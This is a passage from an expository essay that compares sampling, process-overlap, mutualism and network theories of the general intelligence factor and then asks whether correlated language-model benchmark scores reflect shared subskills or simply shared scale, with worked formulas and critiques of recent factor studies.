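Jensen then lists several findings that he considers hard to reconcile with the theory, which suggests that evidence could show at least one version of it to be wrong. In that version, bonds are elements of the brain, and tests that seem alike share more of them. But Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of abstract shapes, correlates strongly with vocabulary, even though it requires almost no knowledge and vocabulary tests depend almost entirely on it. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem similar, yet they correlate less than vocabulary does with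 a test of arranging patterned blocks. Jensen also reports a perfect correlation between how fast people search for a digit on a screen and how fast they search for one in memory, although the two tasks involve different brain processes.

A supporter of bonds could reply that these pairs must overlap either more or less than they seem to. Jensen anticipates this reply and calls it circular, which it is unless someone can measure the overlap independently. The findings show that we can't judge overlap from the content of the tests, but they don't conflict with the formula.

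Jensen's most serious objection concerns brain damage. If two abilities correlate because they share bonds, then destroying one should harm the other. In the earlier example, test A has 800 bonds and test B has 500, of which they share 400. Damage that destroyed a random half of A's bonds would destroy about 200 of the shared ones and leave B with 60% of its bonds. Yet some patients lose one ability almost completely and show no sign of loss in others that normally correlate highly with it. Jensen compares the brain to two electric motors that run off the same battery. Both slow down as the battery runs down, but if one breaks, the other keeps running.

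The objection works only if damage destroys bonds at random and a score falls in proportion to the bonds lost. A stroke usually damages one part of the brain and might mostly destroy bonds that few other abilities use. Blindness, one of Jensen's examples, makes a picture test impossible even if nearly everything else the test requires is intact. Shalizi draws the opposite conclusion from brain damage. He notes that studies of patients have revealed many specific links between abilities, none of which factor analysis had predicted.

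Jensen's battery suggests looking for a physical property of the whole brain that affects every test. Deary and colleagues describe one candidate, the general health of the white matter that connects brain regions. It accounts for about 10% of the variance in g, and adding other brain measures raises the figure to 20%, at least in older people. This is some support for a shared quality, although most of the variance remains unexplained. The evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't establish that healthier white matter raises the scores.

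### Eysenck's test with simple tasks

The psychologist Hans Eysenck approached the question through tasks so simple that they should need very few bonds and therefore have low loadings. If Thomson was right, how quickly people press a button when a light comes on should barely correlate with their intelligence. Eysenck held that reaction times and related measures are strongly related to intelligence, and in 1987 he concluded from such data that the sampling theory was unlikely, according to Tredoux.

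Correlations between a single measure of reaction time and an intelligence score usually fall between about −0.2 and −0.5. They are negative because people who score higher tend to react faster, and they are stronger when the task involves a choice between several buttons. If the intelligence score is a good measure of a person's total strength in the pool, squaring these correlations gives the richness that Thomson's model would need, which is between 4% and 25% of all the bonds. Thomson might have expected about 4% for a simple task, but 25% seems high for pressing buttons.

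Even an easy task can use many abilities. Someone in a reaction-time experiment has to understand the instructions, stay alert for many trials, notice the signal, choose a response and move a finger. Deary and colleagues remark that so-called elementary tasks are never elementary. Researchers also disagree about why such tasks are related to intelligence. Some explain intelligence by the speed of mental processing, and others by the ability to control attention and avoid distraction (Mashburn et al., 2023). If slow responses are partly lapses of attention, a reaction-time task could have a good deal in common with much harder tests.

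Eysenck's test is therefore not decisive. But as Loevinger complained, if we can assume that a simple task uses as many bonds as needed to explain its correlation, no result could count against the theory.

Thomson's theory has more difficulty explaining why psychologists have had so much trouble finding tests that do not correlate. Two tests that each used 1% of the bonds would correlate at only 0.01, so tests of narrow abilities should often be almost independent. J. P. Guilford set out to measure 150 separate abilities and reported that about 24% of 7,082 correlations among his tests were not significantly above zero. Jensen replies that after corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of ability in Guilford's samples, which included US Air Force personnel, every correlation is positive and the average is 0.45. If all the tests used equal shares of the bonds, each would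 have to use 45% of them, which is surprising for tests designed to isolate separate abilities.

The selection of tests explains some of this. Jensen blames part of Guilford's result on tests of "divergent thinking", which he does not accept as tests of ability. Shalizi complains that psychologists generally accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates well with existing ones. A test that used very few bonds would not meet that requirement, so its absence from the standard batteries is only weak evidence that nobody could make one.

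### What could separate the two accounts

In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi suggests that the geometry of people's expected scores might distinguish many bonds from one general ability. A person's expected score on a test is the average they would get if they could take it many times without learning from it. Suppose four tests measure one factor, g, and everything else in the scores is random noise. Each person's level of g then fixes all four expected scores, so if we plotted everyone's expected scores in four dimensions, the points would lie on a single straight line. If the scores come from a thousand bonds, the points can lie anywhere in the space. Shalizi offers this as an idea for future work and wonders whether he has missed something.

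However, the specific abilities in Spearman's theory are stable, unlike random error. Someone with a particular talent for music has it every time they take the test, so averaging over many attempts does not remove it. With a specific ability for each test, the expected scores in Spearman's model can also lie anywhere in the space. The method could therefore rule out a model with one factor and random error, but not the model Spearman proposed. It would also be hard to carry out with people, because they remember tests and improve with practice. Repeated testing would be easier with language models, since a model can take the same test any number of times without learning from it.

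Researchers could also try to identify the parts directly. If they knew which parts of the mind each test used, they could calculate the correlations from the overlap and compare them with the observed ones. Deary and colleagues think that researchers cannot yet use either statistics or biology to decide between Spearman's and Thomson's theories. They compare psychologists to people who classify urine by colour while waiting for someone to discover the nephron, the part of the kidney that produces it. They also warn against inferring the parts from the tests themselves. Working memory, for example, is a popular explanation of g, but psychologists measure it with the same sorts of tests that produce g, and find the two almost identical.

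Researchers could also train or damage some of the parts and observe which scores change, though not every such intervention would distinguish many bonds from g. Suppose practice on test D strengthened all 200 of its bonds equally. Tests A, B and C each share bonds with D in proportion to their richness, so they would improve in proportion to their loadings. Someone who believed in g would expect the same pattern if practice raised g a little and also improved the ability specific to D.

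The intervention has to change bonds that only some of the tests use. In the same example, A and D should share about 48 bonds that neither B nor C uses. Strengthening each of these by half a standard deviation would raise scores on A by 0.85 standard deviations and on D by 1.70, and leave B and C unchanged. A change in g could not do this, because B has a higher loading than D and would have to gain more. A follower of Spearman would have to say that the specific abilities for A and D both happened to improve, or add a group factor for the two tests.

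Jensen describes a real experiment of this general kind. People can normally repeat about seven digits or seven letters after hearing them once, and those who do well with digits tend to do well with letters. After months of daily practice with digits, some people could repeat 70 or more, but they could still repeat only about seven letters. Jensen concludes that practice had not improved any general capacity for memory, let alone g. The result shows that correlations between tests can be a poor guide to the effects of training, but it does not favour either theory. Spearman could say that practice had improved an ability specific to digits, and Thomson that it had strengthened bonds used only by the digit test. To support the bonds theory, an experiment would have to show that practice on one test improves scores on a second but not on a third with a higher loading on g.

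## What do later models of overlap change?

Random sampling from a single pool of bonds produces no group factors, but real intelligence tests have them. Two verbal tests usually still correlate after we remove the general factor, g, and so do two spatial tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* counts this as a failure of the older sampling models, which do not explain the hierarchy that psychologists now describe, in which broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability sit below g.

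The simplest fix is to divide the pool of bonds. Suppose there are 100 general bonds that any test may use, 100 that only verbal tests use, and 100 that only spatial tests use. Each test uses a random half of the general bonds and a random half of its own domain's bonds, for a total of 100. Two verbal tests then share about 25 general and 25 verbal bonds, so Thomson's formula gives a correlation of 50/100, or 0.5. A verbal test and a spatial test share only about 25 general bonds, so they correlate at 0.25.

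For two verbal and two spatial tests, multiplying the two correlations within domains gives 0.25, while multiplying two correlations across domains gives 0.06. The tetrad difference is therefore 0.19 instead of zero. With more tests in each domain, factor analysis would give a general factor, a verbal group factor and a spatial group factor. Every test would load at 0.5 on the general factor and at 0.5 on the group factor for its own domain. With the general factor held constant, two verbal tests still correlate at 0.33, but a verbal and a spatial test do not correlate. As with an undivided pool, no single bond has to be common to all the tests.

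We could reproduce almost any set of group factors by choosing the pools to suit the data, so a good fit is weak evidence that the pools exist. We also need an independent reason to put an ability in one pool rather than another.

### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to supply such a reason in 2016 with process overlap theory. They replaced Thomson's unspecified bonds with mental processes that psychologists had identified in research on working memory, the system that holds information in mind while a person uses it. Some of these are executive processes, which direct attention, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. Most tests require some executive processes, whatever their content. Other processes are required only by tests in a particular domain, such as language or space. No single process is necessary for every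 item on every test.

The theory also changes how the parts combine. For one person and one test item, its equation is

P = ∏ₗ 1 / (1 + e^(−Sₗ)), where Sₗ = Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)

P is the probability that the person solves the item, and θₗₘ is the person's strength in process m of domain l. The item's difficulty in that domain is bₗ, and aₗ sets how sharply success depends on strength. The sum Σ runs over the processes that the item uses in that domain. The fraction turns this sum into the probability of meeting the item's demands in that domain, and ∏ multiplies these probabilities across all the domains.

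Processes within a domain add together, so a strength in one can compensate for a weakness in another. Someone who is poor at rotating shapes mentally might make up for it with a good memory for positions. The chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of meeting each domain's demands, so one domain cannot compensate for another. If the chance of meeting the spatial demands is 12%, the chance of solving the item cannot exceed 12%, however strong the person's executive processes are.

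For example, an item might need both executive and spatial processes and be of average difficulty in both domains. We measure a person's total strength in each domain in standard deviations above the average, and set a to 1 and b to 0. The last column shows the probability if we added the two strengths before converting them.

| Person | Executive strength | Spatial strength | Executive probability | Spatial probability | Probability of solving the item | If the domains added |
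|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in both | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Strong executive, weak spatial | 2 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The same person after executive training | 4 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| The same person after spatial training instead | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

In process overlap theory, the spatial training more than quadruples the probability of success, while the executive training barely changes it. If the domains' contributions were added together instead, both kinds of training would help equally.

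### Additive and conjunctive scoring

Thomson's dice use additive scoring, in which a task score is the sum or average of its subskills, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The opposite is conjunctive scoring, in which a task succeeds only if every subskill it needs succeeds. Long multiplication is close to conjunctive, because a pupil who knows every times table but cannot carry digits will get most answers wrong. Process overlap theory combines the two rules.

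Suppose a task needs five subskills, each of which works 90% of the time, independently of the others. Their average success rate is 90%, but all five work together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If one subskill drops to 50%, the average falls only to 82%, while the chance that all five work falls to 33%.

The two rules also differ in how much improving one subskill raises the score. With additive scoring, raising one of the five subskills by ten percentage points always raises the average by two. With conjunctive scoring, the gain is ten points multiplied by the success rates of the other four subskills. This is 6.6 points if all four work 90% of the time, but only 0.7 if one of them works 10% of the time and the other three stay at 90%. Practice can therefore improve a subskill that two tasks share but visibly raise the score on only one of them, because the other task also needs a subskill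 that is still weak.

Correlations reveal little about which rule applies. Imagine two tests that each have two parts, one shared and one of their own. Each part has a probability of success that varies independently between people, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under additive scoring, Thomson's formula gives a correlation of 1/2 between people's expected scores. Under conjunctive scoring, the correlation is

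r = 1 / (2 + σ²/μ²)

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this is 0.46. Few studies could detect so small a difference, especially when nobody knows the true amount of overlap. The results are close because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If the logarithms of the parts vary equally, Thomson's formula applies exactly to the logarithms of the success probabilities.

### Testing process overlap theory

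Conway, Kovacs and three colleagues simulated the theory in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. They gave each of 1,000 imaginary people 200 independent processes, of which 50 were executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 specific to fluid reasoning, the solving of unfamiliar problems. Each person took three verbal, three spatial and three fluid tests of 100 items each. A verbal or spatial item used an average of six executive processes and 14 from its own domain. A fluid item used an average of 14 executive processes and six fluid ones, because the theory holds that fluid reasoning relies most on executive processes.

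A model with g above three group factors fitted the resulting scores well in all 200 runs. As expected from the design, the fluid factor had the highest loading on g. Three other tests, each aimed at a different set of executive processes, together explained 48% of the variance in g. Independent processes can therefore reproduce the hierarchy that psychologists find in real scores.

However, the executive processes in this simulation are more general than Thomson's bonds. Each has a 12% chance of being in any verbal item, so it appears in about 12 of the 100 items on a verbal test. Almost every test therefore uses all 50 executive processes, although no single item does. Weakening one process would slightly lower the scores on all nine tests, so a defender of general ability could say that g measures the whole set of 50. Conway and his colleagues accept that this would be a fair description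 if the processes were interchangeable. They argue that the processes are not interchangeable, since researchers have already distinguished goal maintenance, selective attention and several others. The disagreement then depends on whether anyone can measure the executive processes separately.

The same article reanalysed three data sets, with 243, 234 and 945 people, to see whether three executive functions each helped to explain g, as the theory predicts. Updating, which means replacing old information in working memory with new, was a strong predictor in every data set. Inhibition, which means suppressing an automatic response, and shifting between tasks were not strong predictors. Conway and his colleagues blame the measurement tasks, which they think mix several processes together. The statistical model also fitted two of the three data sets poorly, so the result is not clear evidence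 for or against the theory.

Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, tried to isolate these executive processes in 237 young adults. They separated executive processes from general speed by comparing easier and harder versions of the same task. For example, they measured how much people slowed down when switching between two ways of sorting numbers. The executive factors they could measure did not correlate with one another, which supports the theory's claim that executive processes are independent.

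But those factors were only weakly related to fluid intelligence, if at all. The correlation was −0.22 for the time people needed to remove outdated information from memory, −0.16 for the slowdown from mixing two tasks, and about zero for the slowdown from switching between them. General response time on the inhibition and shifting tasks had a stronger correlation of −0.36, but the intelligence tests had time limits, which may have made the connection look stronger than it is. Frischkorn and von Bastian could not measure inhibition reliably.

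They add that a defender could still reconcile these results with the theory by treating general speed as a mixture of many executive processes. Loevinger saw the same difficulty in Thomson's bonds. Process overlap theory improves on the bonds model by naming its parts, but it remains hard to refute until researchers agree on how to measure them.

The theory makes clearer predictions about training. Improving a verbal process should help only on tests that use it. Improving an executive process should help on tests in many domains, most of all on fluid reasoning, but less for people whose weakness lies elsewhere. Frischkorn and von Bastian took their data from a 2018 training study whose title reports "the absence of transfer" from practice in updating. If that practice strengthened an executive process, scores on other tests should have risen. But people may only have learned better ways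 of doing the practice tasks.

### Mutualism

In both Thomson's model and process overlap theory, the underlying abilities can remain independent throughout life. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that the abilities themselves become correlated as a child develops, because each helps others to grow. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to develop better strategies, and these in turn make the child's memory more efficient. They called this mutualism, after the relationship between species that benefit each other, and borrowed their equation from ecology:

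dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability i is growing, and xᵢ is its present level. The first term on the right is the growth it would have on its own. That growth speeds up at first, then slows and stops as the ability approaches its limit, Kᵢ. The growth rate aᵢ sets how quickly this happens. The second term is the growth added by the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of ability j's effect on i. Growth rates and limits differ between people, but the effects in M are the same for everyone.

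The ability stops growing when the two terms sum to zero. Dividing both by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ and rearranging gives its final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An ability therefore ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the other abilities. In the main simulation, 1,000 people each had 16 abilities with independent limits averaging 3, and every effect in M was 0.05. The other 15 abilities raised each one, so the average final level x satisfies x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, which gives x = 12.

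Solving the equations for all 16 abilities shows why they correlate. Apart from a constant factor, each ability's final level is its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. A person's sum contributes equally to all 16 abilities, so a higher sum raises them all. The expected correlation between any two abilities is 0.51, and the simulated correlations were close to 0.5. A single factor fitted them well. Without mutual help, the correlations disappeared. When the limits themselves were correlated instead, to represent g, the results looked almost the same as those from mutualism.

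Group factors arise if some abilities help each other more than others. Van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four groups of four, with effects of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. The equations then give correlations of about 0.25 within a group and half that between groups. A hierarchy of four group factors and one general factor fitted the simulated scores. The positive manifold also survived when some of the effects were zero or slightly harmful. With 16 abilities and equal effects, however, each effect must stay below 1/15, or about 0.067, or growth never stops. That limit is not far above the value in the main simulation.

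van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain how this differs from sampling. If tests correlate only because they overlap, then tests that each measured a single elementary ability would not correlate. If mutualism is right, even perfectly pure tests would. They think both causes probably operate, and combine them in a larger model in which abilities help one another and each test also draws on several abilities. It allows some abilities, such as working memory, to have more influence than others. It also includes the environment, since a child who does well at something may get better teaching in it.

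Some evidence from development is consistent with mutualism. A 1949 study found that children's test scores in their first three years had almost no correlation with their scores at 18, while scores from later childhood correlated highly. The mutualism equation gives a similar pattern, because early levels depend mainly on starting points and growth rates, which have no effect on the final level. The finding is not decisive, since infant tests may measure different things from later tests. *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) cites six studies as favouring mutualism over g. Two of them examine how vocabulary and reasoning support each other's growth, one in young children and one in adolescents and young adults. Van der Maas and colleagues also found in 2017 that a network of direct links fitted scores on a standard adult intelligence test better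 than a hierarchy with g at the top. But they dropped non-significant links, which probably gave the network an advantage over a model specified in advance.

Gignac looked for another sign of mutualism: if abilities start out independent and become linked, the general factor should grow stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) estimated the factor's strength in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. It rose only slightly up to about age ten, and differences in the number of tests given to each age group could explain much or all of the rise. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations. Van der Maas and Kan disputed his premise because the equation does not fix the age at which the general factor should appear, which depends on how quickly the abilities grow. This weakens Gignac's test but also makes the theory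 harder to refute.

Under Thomson's model, strengthening a shared bond immediately improves every test that includes it, whereas under mutualism, training one ability should improve the others only later, as it helps them grow. If the training raised the ability's level but not its limit, the ability would gradually return to its old level and the benefits to the others would fade. If it raised the limit, the gains would persist, and in the simulation with equal effects each of the other abilities would eventually gain a sixth as much as the trained one. Van der Maas and colleagues consider it an advantage that weak and scattered links are enough to produce a general factor, because learning in one area often does little for others.

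### Knowledge as a network

The abilities in mutualism are broad, such as memory and vocabulary. *The Wiring of Intelligence* (2019), by Alexander Savi and three colleagues including van der Maas, applies the network idea to much smaller pieces. It describes intelligence as a growing network in which a person connects new facts and procedures. Each person has their own network, so two people with the same test score may know different things and connect them differently.

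Savi and colleagues give the example of a child learning to add. If the child memorises the answer to one sum, that fact may have no links to the rest of the network. Sums that the child solves by the same procedure become linked. A faulty procedure also links the sums it causes the child to get wrong. In the model, each fact or procedure is either mastered or not, and two can be linked only if they are in the same state.

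This rule is enough to produce positive correlations. Suppose a chain of links connects two facts in 20% of people, who must therefore have mastered both or neither. If each fact is as likely to be mastered as not, the two facts match by chance in half of the other 80%. They match in 60% of people overall and differ in 40%, which gives a correlation of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. In this simple case, the correlation between two facts always equals the probability that a chain of links connects them. If links are more common within subjects than between them, correlations are higher within subjects, and group factors appear below the general factor.

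The evidence for this model in people is still thin. The model reproduces the Matthew effect, in which an early gap in ability widens over time, but Savi and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found gaps both widening and closing, and that the evidence doesn't clearly favor either. They also admit that nobody has yet specified exactly what the facts, procedures and links in these networks are. The model shares this weakness with Thomson's bonds, although a researcher can at least observe a child solving an arithmetic problem.

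In Savi and colleagues' network model, the effect of training depends on where the trained item sits in the network. Memorising one unconnected sum should improve performance on that sum alone, whereas correcting a faulty way of carrying digits could fix a whole cluster of errors. The effect is less clear if a child learns the right answer to only one sum in such a cluster, because either that sum loses its links to the others or the others become correct too. Savi and colleagues expect the network to rewire itself to resolve such conflicts, but they have not yet fully worked out how it grows, so the model does not predict how far the gain would spread.

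## Do correlated benchmark scores show that language model skills overlap?

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than people's scores on intelligence tests. Overlapping subskills could explain this, but so could differences in scale. A developer who spends more on computing power and data improves many subskills at once, so two scores can rise together even if the tasks share no subskills. Researchers have measured the correlations across thousands of models, but nobody has cleanly separated these two causes.

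### Early factor studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a standard collection of language model tests. The models had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

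The three-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.70 on a common fit index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. This is unsurprising, because it had to estimate 81 loadings from only 29 language models. Larger language models did better on all three factors, and the factors' correlations with the logarithm of size ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. Language models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single general ability would not produce opposite signs. However, the comparison is between different language models, so it doesn't establish that fine-tuning caused either difference.

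In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They started with 3,862 models, many of them near-copies, and cut the list to 591. The correlations among 12 tests averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. A general factor explained 66% of the variance.

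They expected four group factors below the general one, but that model produced impossible results, including negative variances. They then fitted a model with a general factor and one group factor for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what these factors explained. This model fitted acceptably, but they chose it after seeing the data. They had also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which may have made the general factor somewhat stronger.

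The correlations between benchmark scores are a poor guide to what the tests have in common. The lowest, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Correcting for the unreliability of these short sets raises it only to 0.44. The correlation between US history and health knowledge is 0.95. If correlations measured overlap, US history and health knowledge would overlap far more than the two sets of elementary mathematics questions do.

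### Studies published in 2026

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports loadings on the general factor from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. If each benchmark's squared loading were its richness, GPQA Diamond would draw on 89% of all subskills, and Terminal-Bench, in which models operate a computer by typing commands, would draw on 70%. Multiple-choice science questions are very unlikely to draw on so many of a model's subskills, which suggests that something other than overlap contributes to the correlations.

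Scores on creative tasks are also correlated. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The result was almost the same with only five of the domains. It was also stable across 500 random selections of 60 models, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual models. But these checks can't distinguish a general creative ability from differences in scale, because either would affect every domain and nearly every selection of models.

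*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most recent analysis, uses July 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation that runs the same tests on many companies' models. The data cover 421 configurations, which can include the same model with different reasoning settings, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance.

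These percentages come from different methods and are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Models | Tests | Leading factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% for the largest of three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that five factors explained |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for a single factor |
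| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% for a single factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% for the first component |

Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are, partly because they use different rules for counting them. Zhu found one using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would usually produce. Zhu also cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight. That study used the rule that gave the wrong number of causes in all of McFarland's simulations.

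In a second test, Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other eleven instead of counting factors, first using one general factor and then three. Three factors predicted the benchmarks of professional and computer-based work better, by about 4% of a benchmark's variance, and also improved predictions for the other eight. The advantage disappeared when Zhu replaced the linear prediction methods with decision-tree methods. The scores therefore probably contain some structure beyond a single dimension, but not much.

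In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions, rather than benchmark totals, from more than 4,000 models. Of the six structures they compared, one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted answers they had held back. A general factor alone did worse, so each benchmark also measures something of its own. Even with the best structure, some questions were more closely related than the factors could explain.

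### How shared scale produces correlations

Two tests that share no bonds can still correlate strongly if all bonds tend to be even slightly stronger in some test-takers than in others, as an earlier example showed. For people, this general difference was only a supposition, but for language models it has a known cause, shared scale. Some models have more compute, more data and better training than others, which raises many of their subskills together.

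Suppose that task A averages n subskills and task B averages n different ones. Across models, each subskill has a variance of 1, and shared scale makes any two of them correlate at ρ. We can work with sums instead of averages, because this doesn't change the correlation between the tasks. Each of A's n subskills forms a pair with each of B's, so the covariance of the two sums is n²ρ. The variance of each sum is n, from the subskills themselves, plus n(n − 1)ρ, from the correlations between them. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

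r = n²ρ / (n + n(n − 1)ρ) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 subskills per task and a correlation of only 0.1 between subskills, the tasks correlate at 10/10.9, or 0.92, because averaging largely cancels the independent parts of the subskills and keeps the part they share. Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

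| Subskills per task | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Even if tasks had no subskills in common, their benchmark scores would all correlate positively as long as scale improved all of their subskills a little. This pattern of correlations, called a positive manifold, is therefore not evidence of overlap in language models.

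Shared scale also makes real overlap hard to see. If the tasks share a fraction f of their subskills, and r₀ is the correlation that scale alone would produce, the same calculation gives

r = r₀ + f(1 − r₀)

When scale has no effect, sharing half of the subskills raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5. When scale alone produces a correlation of 0.92, the same overlap raises it only to 0.96. With 39 models, a correlation of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.025, so a study of that size could barely detect the difference.

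We could rearrange the formula to estimate f, but only if we knew r₀ very accurately. Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.85. If scale alone would produce a correlation of 0.80, the tasks share a quarter of their subskills, but if it would produce 0.84, they share only 6%.

### Adjusting for size

Researchers can try to measure the effect of scale and remove it, and part of that effect is easy to measure. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, with most of the gain below about 10 billion parameters. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variance in scores to model size. They also found that the relation between size and the general factor was very consistent across different kinds of model, while the relation between size and raw benchmark scores was not. We would expect this if the general factor largely measured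 scale.

Kearns adjusted for model size most directly. The study used 4,395 models' scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning and language puzzles. For each part, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted the score from the number of parameters. Kearns then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across the parts. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of parts became slightly negatively correlated.

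The remaining 0.48 could reflect overlap, but the number of parameters measures only one aspect of scale. Two models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text and in how well developers tuned them afterwards. If each task averaged 100 separate subskills, these differences could account for the whole 0.48 by producing a correlation of only 0.009 between subskills.

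Kearns also argues that including model size in the factor model removes a misleading general factor. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. In Kearns's preferred model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But besides letting size influence the factors, this model converted the percentage scores to a scale that allows for guessing and stretches out differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns converted the scores but left out size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so it was the conversion that broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size.

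### Krakauer's attempts to separate the causes

Krakauer used release dates instead of size because developers often keep the size of their leading models secret. The main analysis covers 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond.

Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. After Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which implies that the average correlation fell from about 0.87 to 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment to the newer data, and the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to about 60%.

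Krakauer describes the correlation that remains after removing the time trend as "genuine shared structure". But models released at the same time can differ greatly in scale, and removing a time trend does not remove those differences. The data include Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which Anthropic announced together in March 2024 as a large, a medium and a small model. With 100 separate subskills per benchmark, a leftover correlation of 0.024 between subskills would produce the remaining correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks. Removing the trend may also remove evidence of overlap, if later models are better partly because they have improved at a subskill that several benchmarks share.

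The next approach was to compare models within periods short enough for the time trend to matter less. This analysis left out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer takes the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have become more specialised, as developers trained some for programming and others to reason at length before answering. The samples are too small to establish this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real correlation, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. Values this high are more common with only four models, so the figure for the last period could have arisen without any correlation. Krakauer accepts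 that four models are too few for a statistical test.

The two middle periods have more data, and in both the first component is larger than chance would explain. The decline between them, from 92% to 80%, is less certain, because with seven models a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.2. Even if the decline is real, it could have happened without any change in how the models' skills are organised. Average scores on the five-benchmark set rose from 59% to 80% between these periods, which left less room for the best models to stand out. The models may also have become more alike in scale. With 100 separate subskills per task and an initial ρ of 0.1, halving the variance in scale would lower the correlation between tasks from 0.92 to 0.85.

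### Correlations after removing the first component

In a third approach, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills, such as one between knowledge and programming.

Most of this follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Suppose a model's standardised scores are 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6. Their average is 1.0, and subtracting it leaves remainders of 0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.4 and −0.4. These remainders always add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another.

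This determines the average correlation. Let there be K benchmarks, whose remainders have equal variance v and an average covariance of c. Because the remainders sum to zero for every model, the variance of their sum is also zero:

Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0

The average correlation, c/v, is therefore −1/(K − 1). With five benchmarks this is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Scores made up of one general level and random noise would give the same average without any trade-off between skills. With four benchmarks the average must be about −0.33, so we should expect mostly negative correlations in any period. This weakens Krakauer's evidence for lasting trade-offs, which was that four of the six pairs among four benchmarks were negatively correlated in both of the middle periods.

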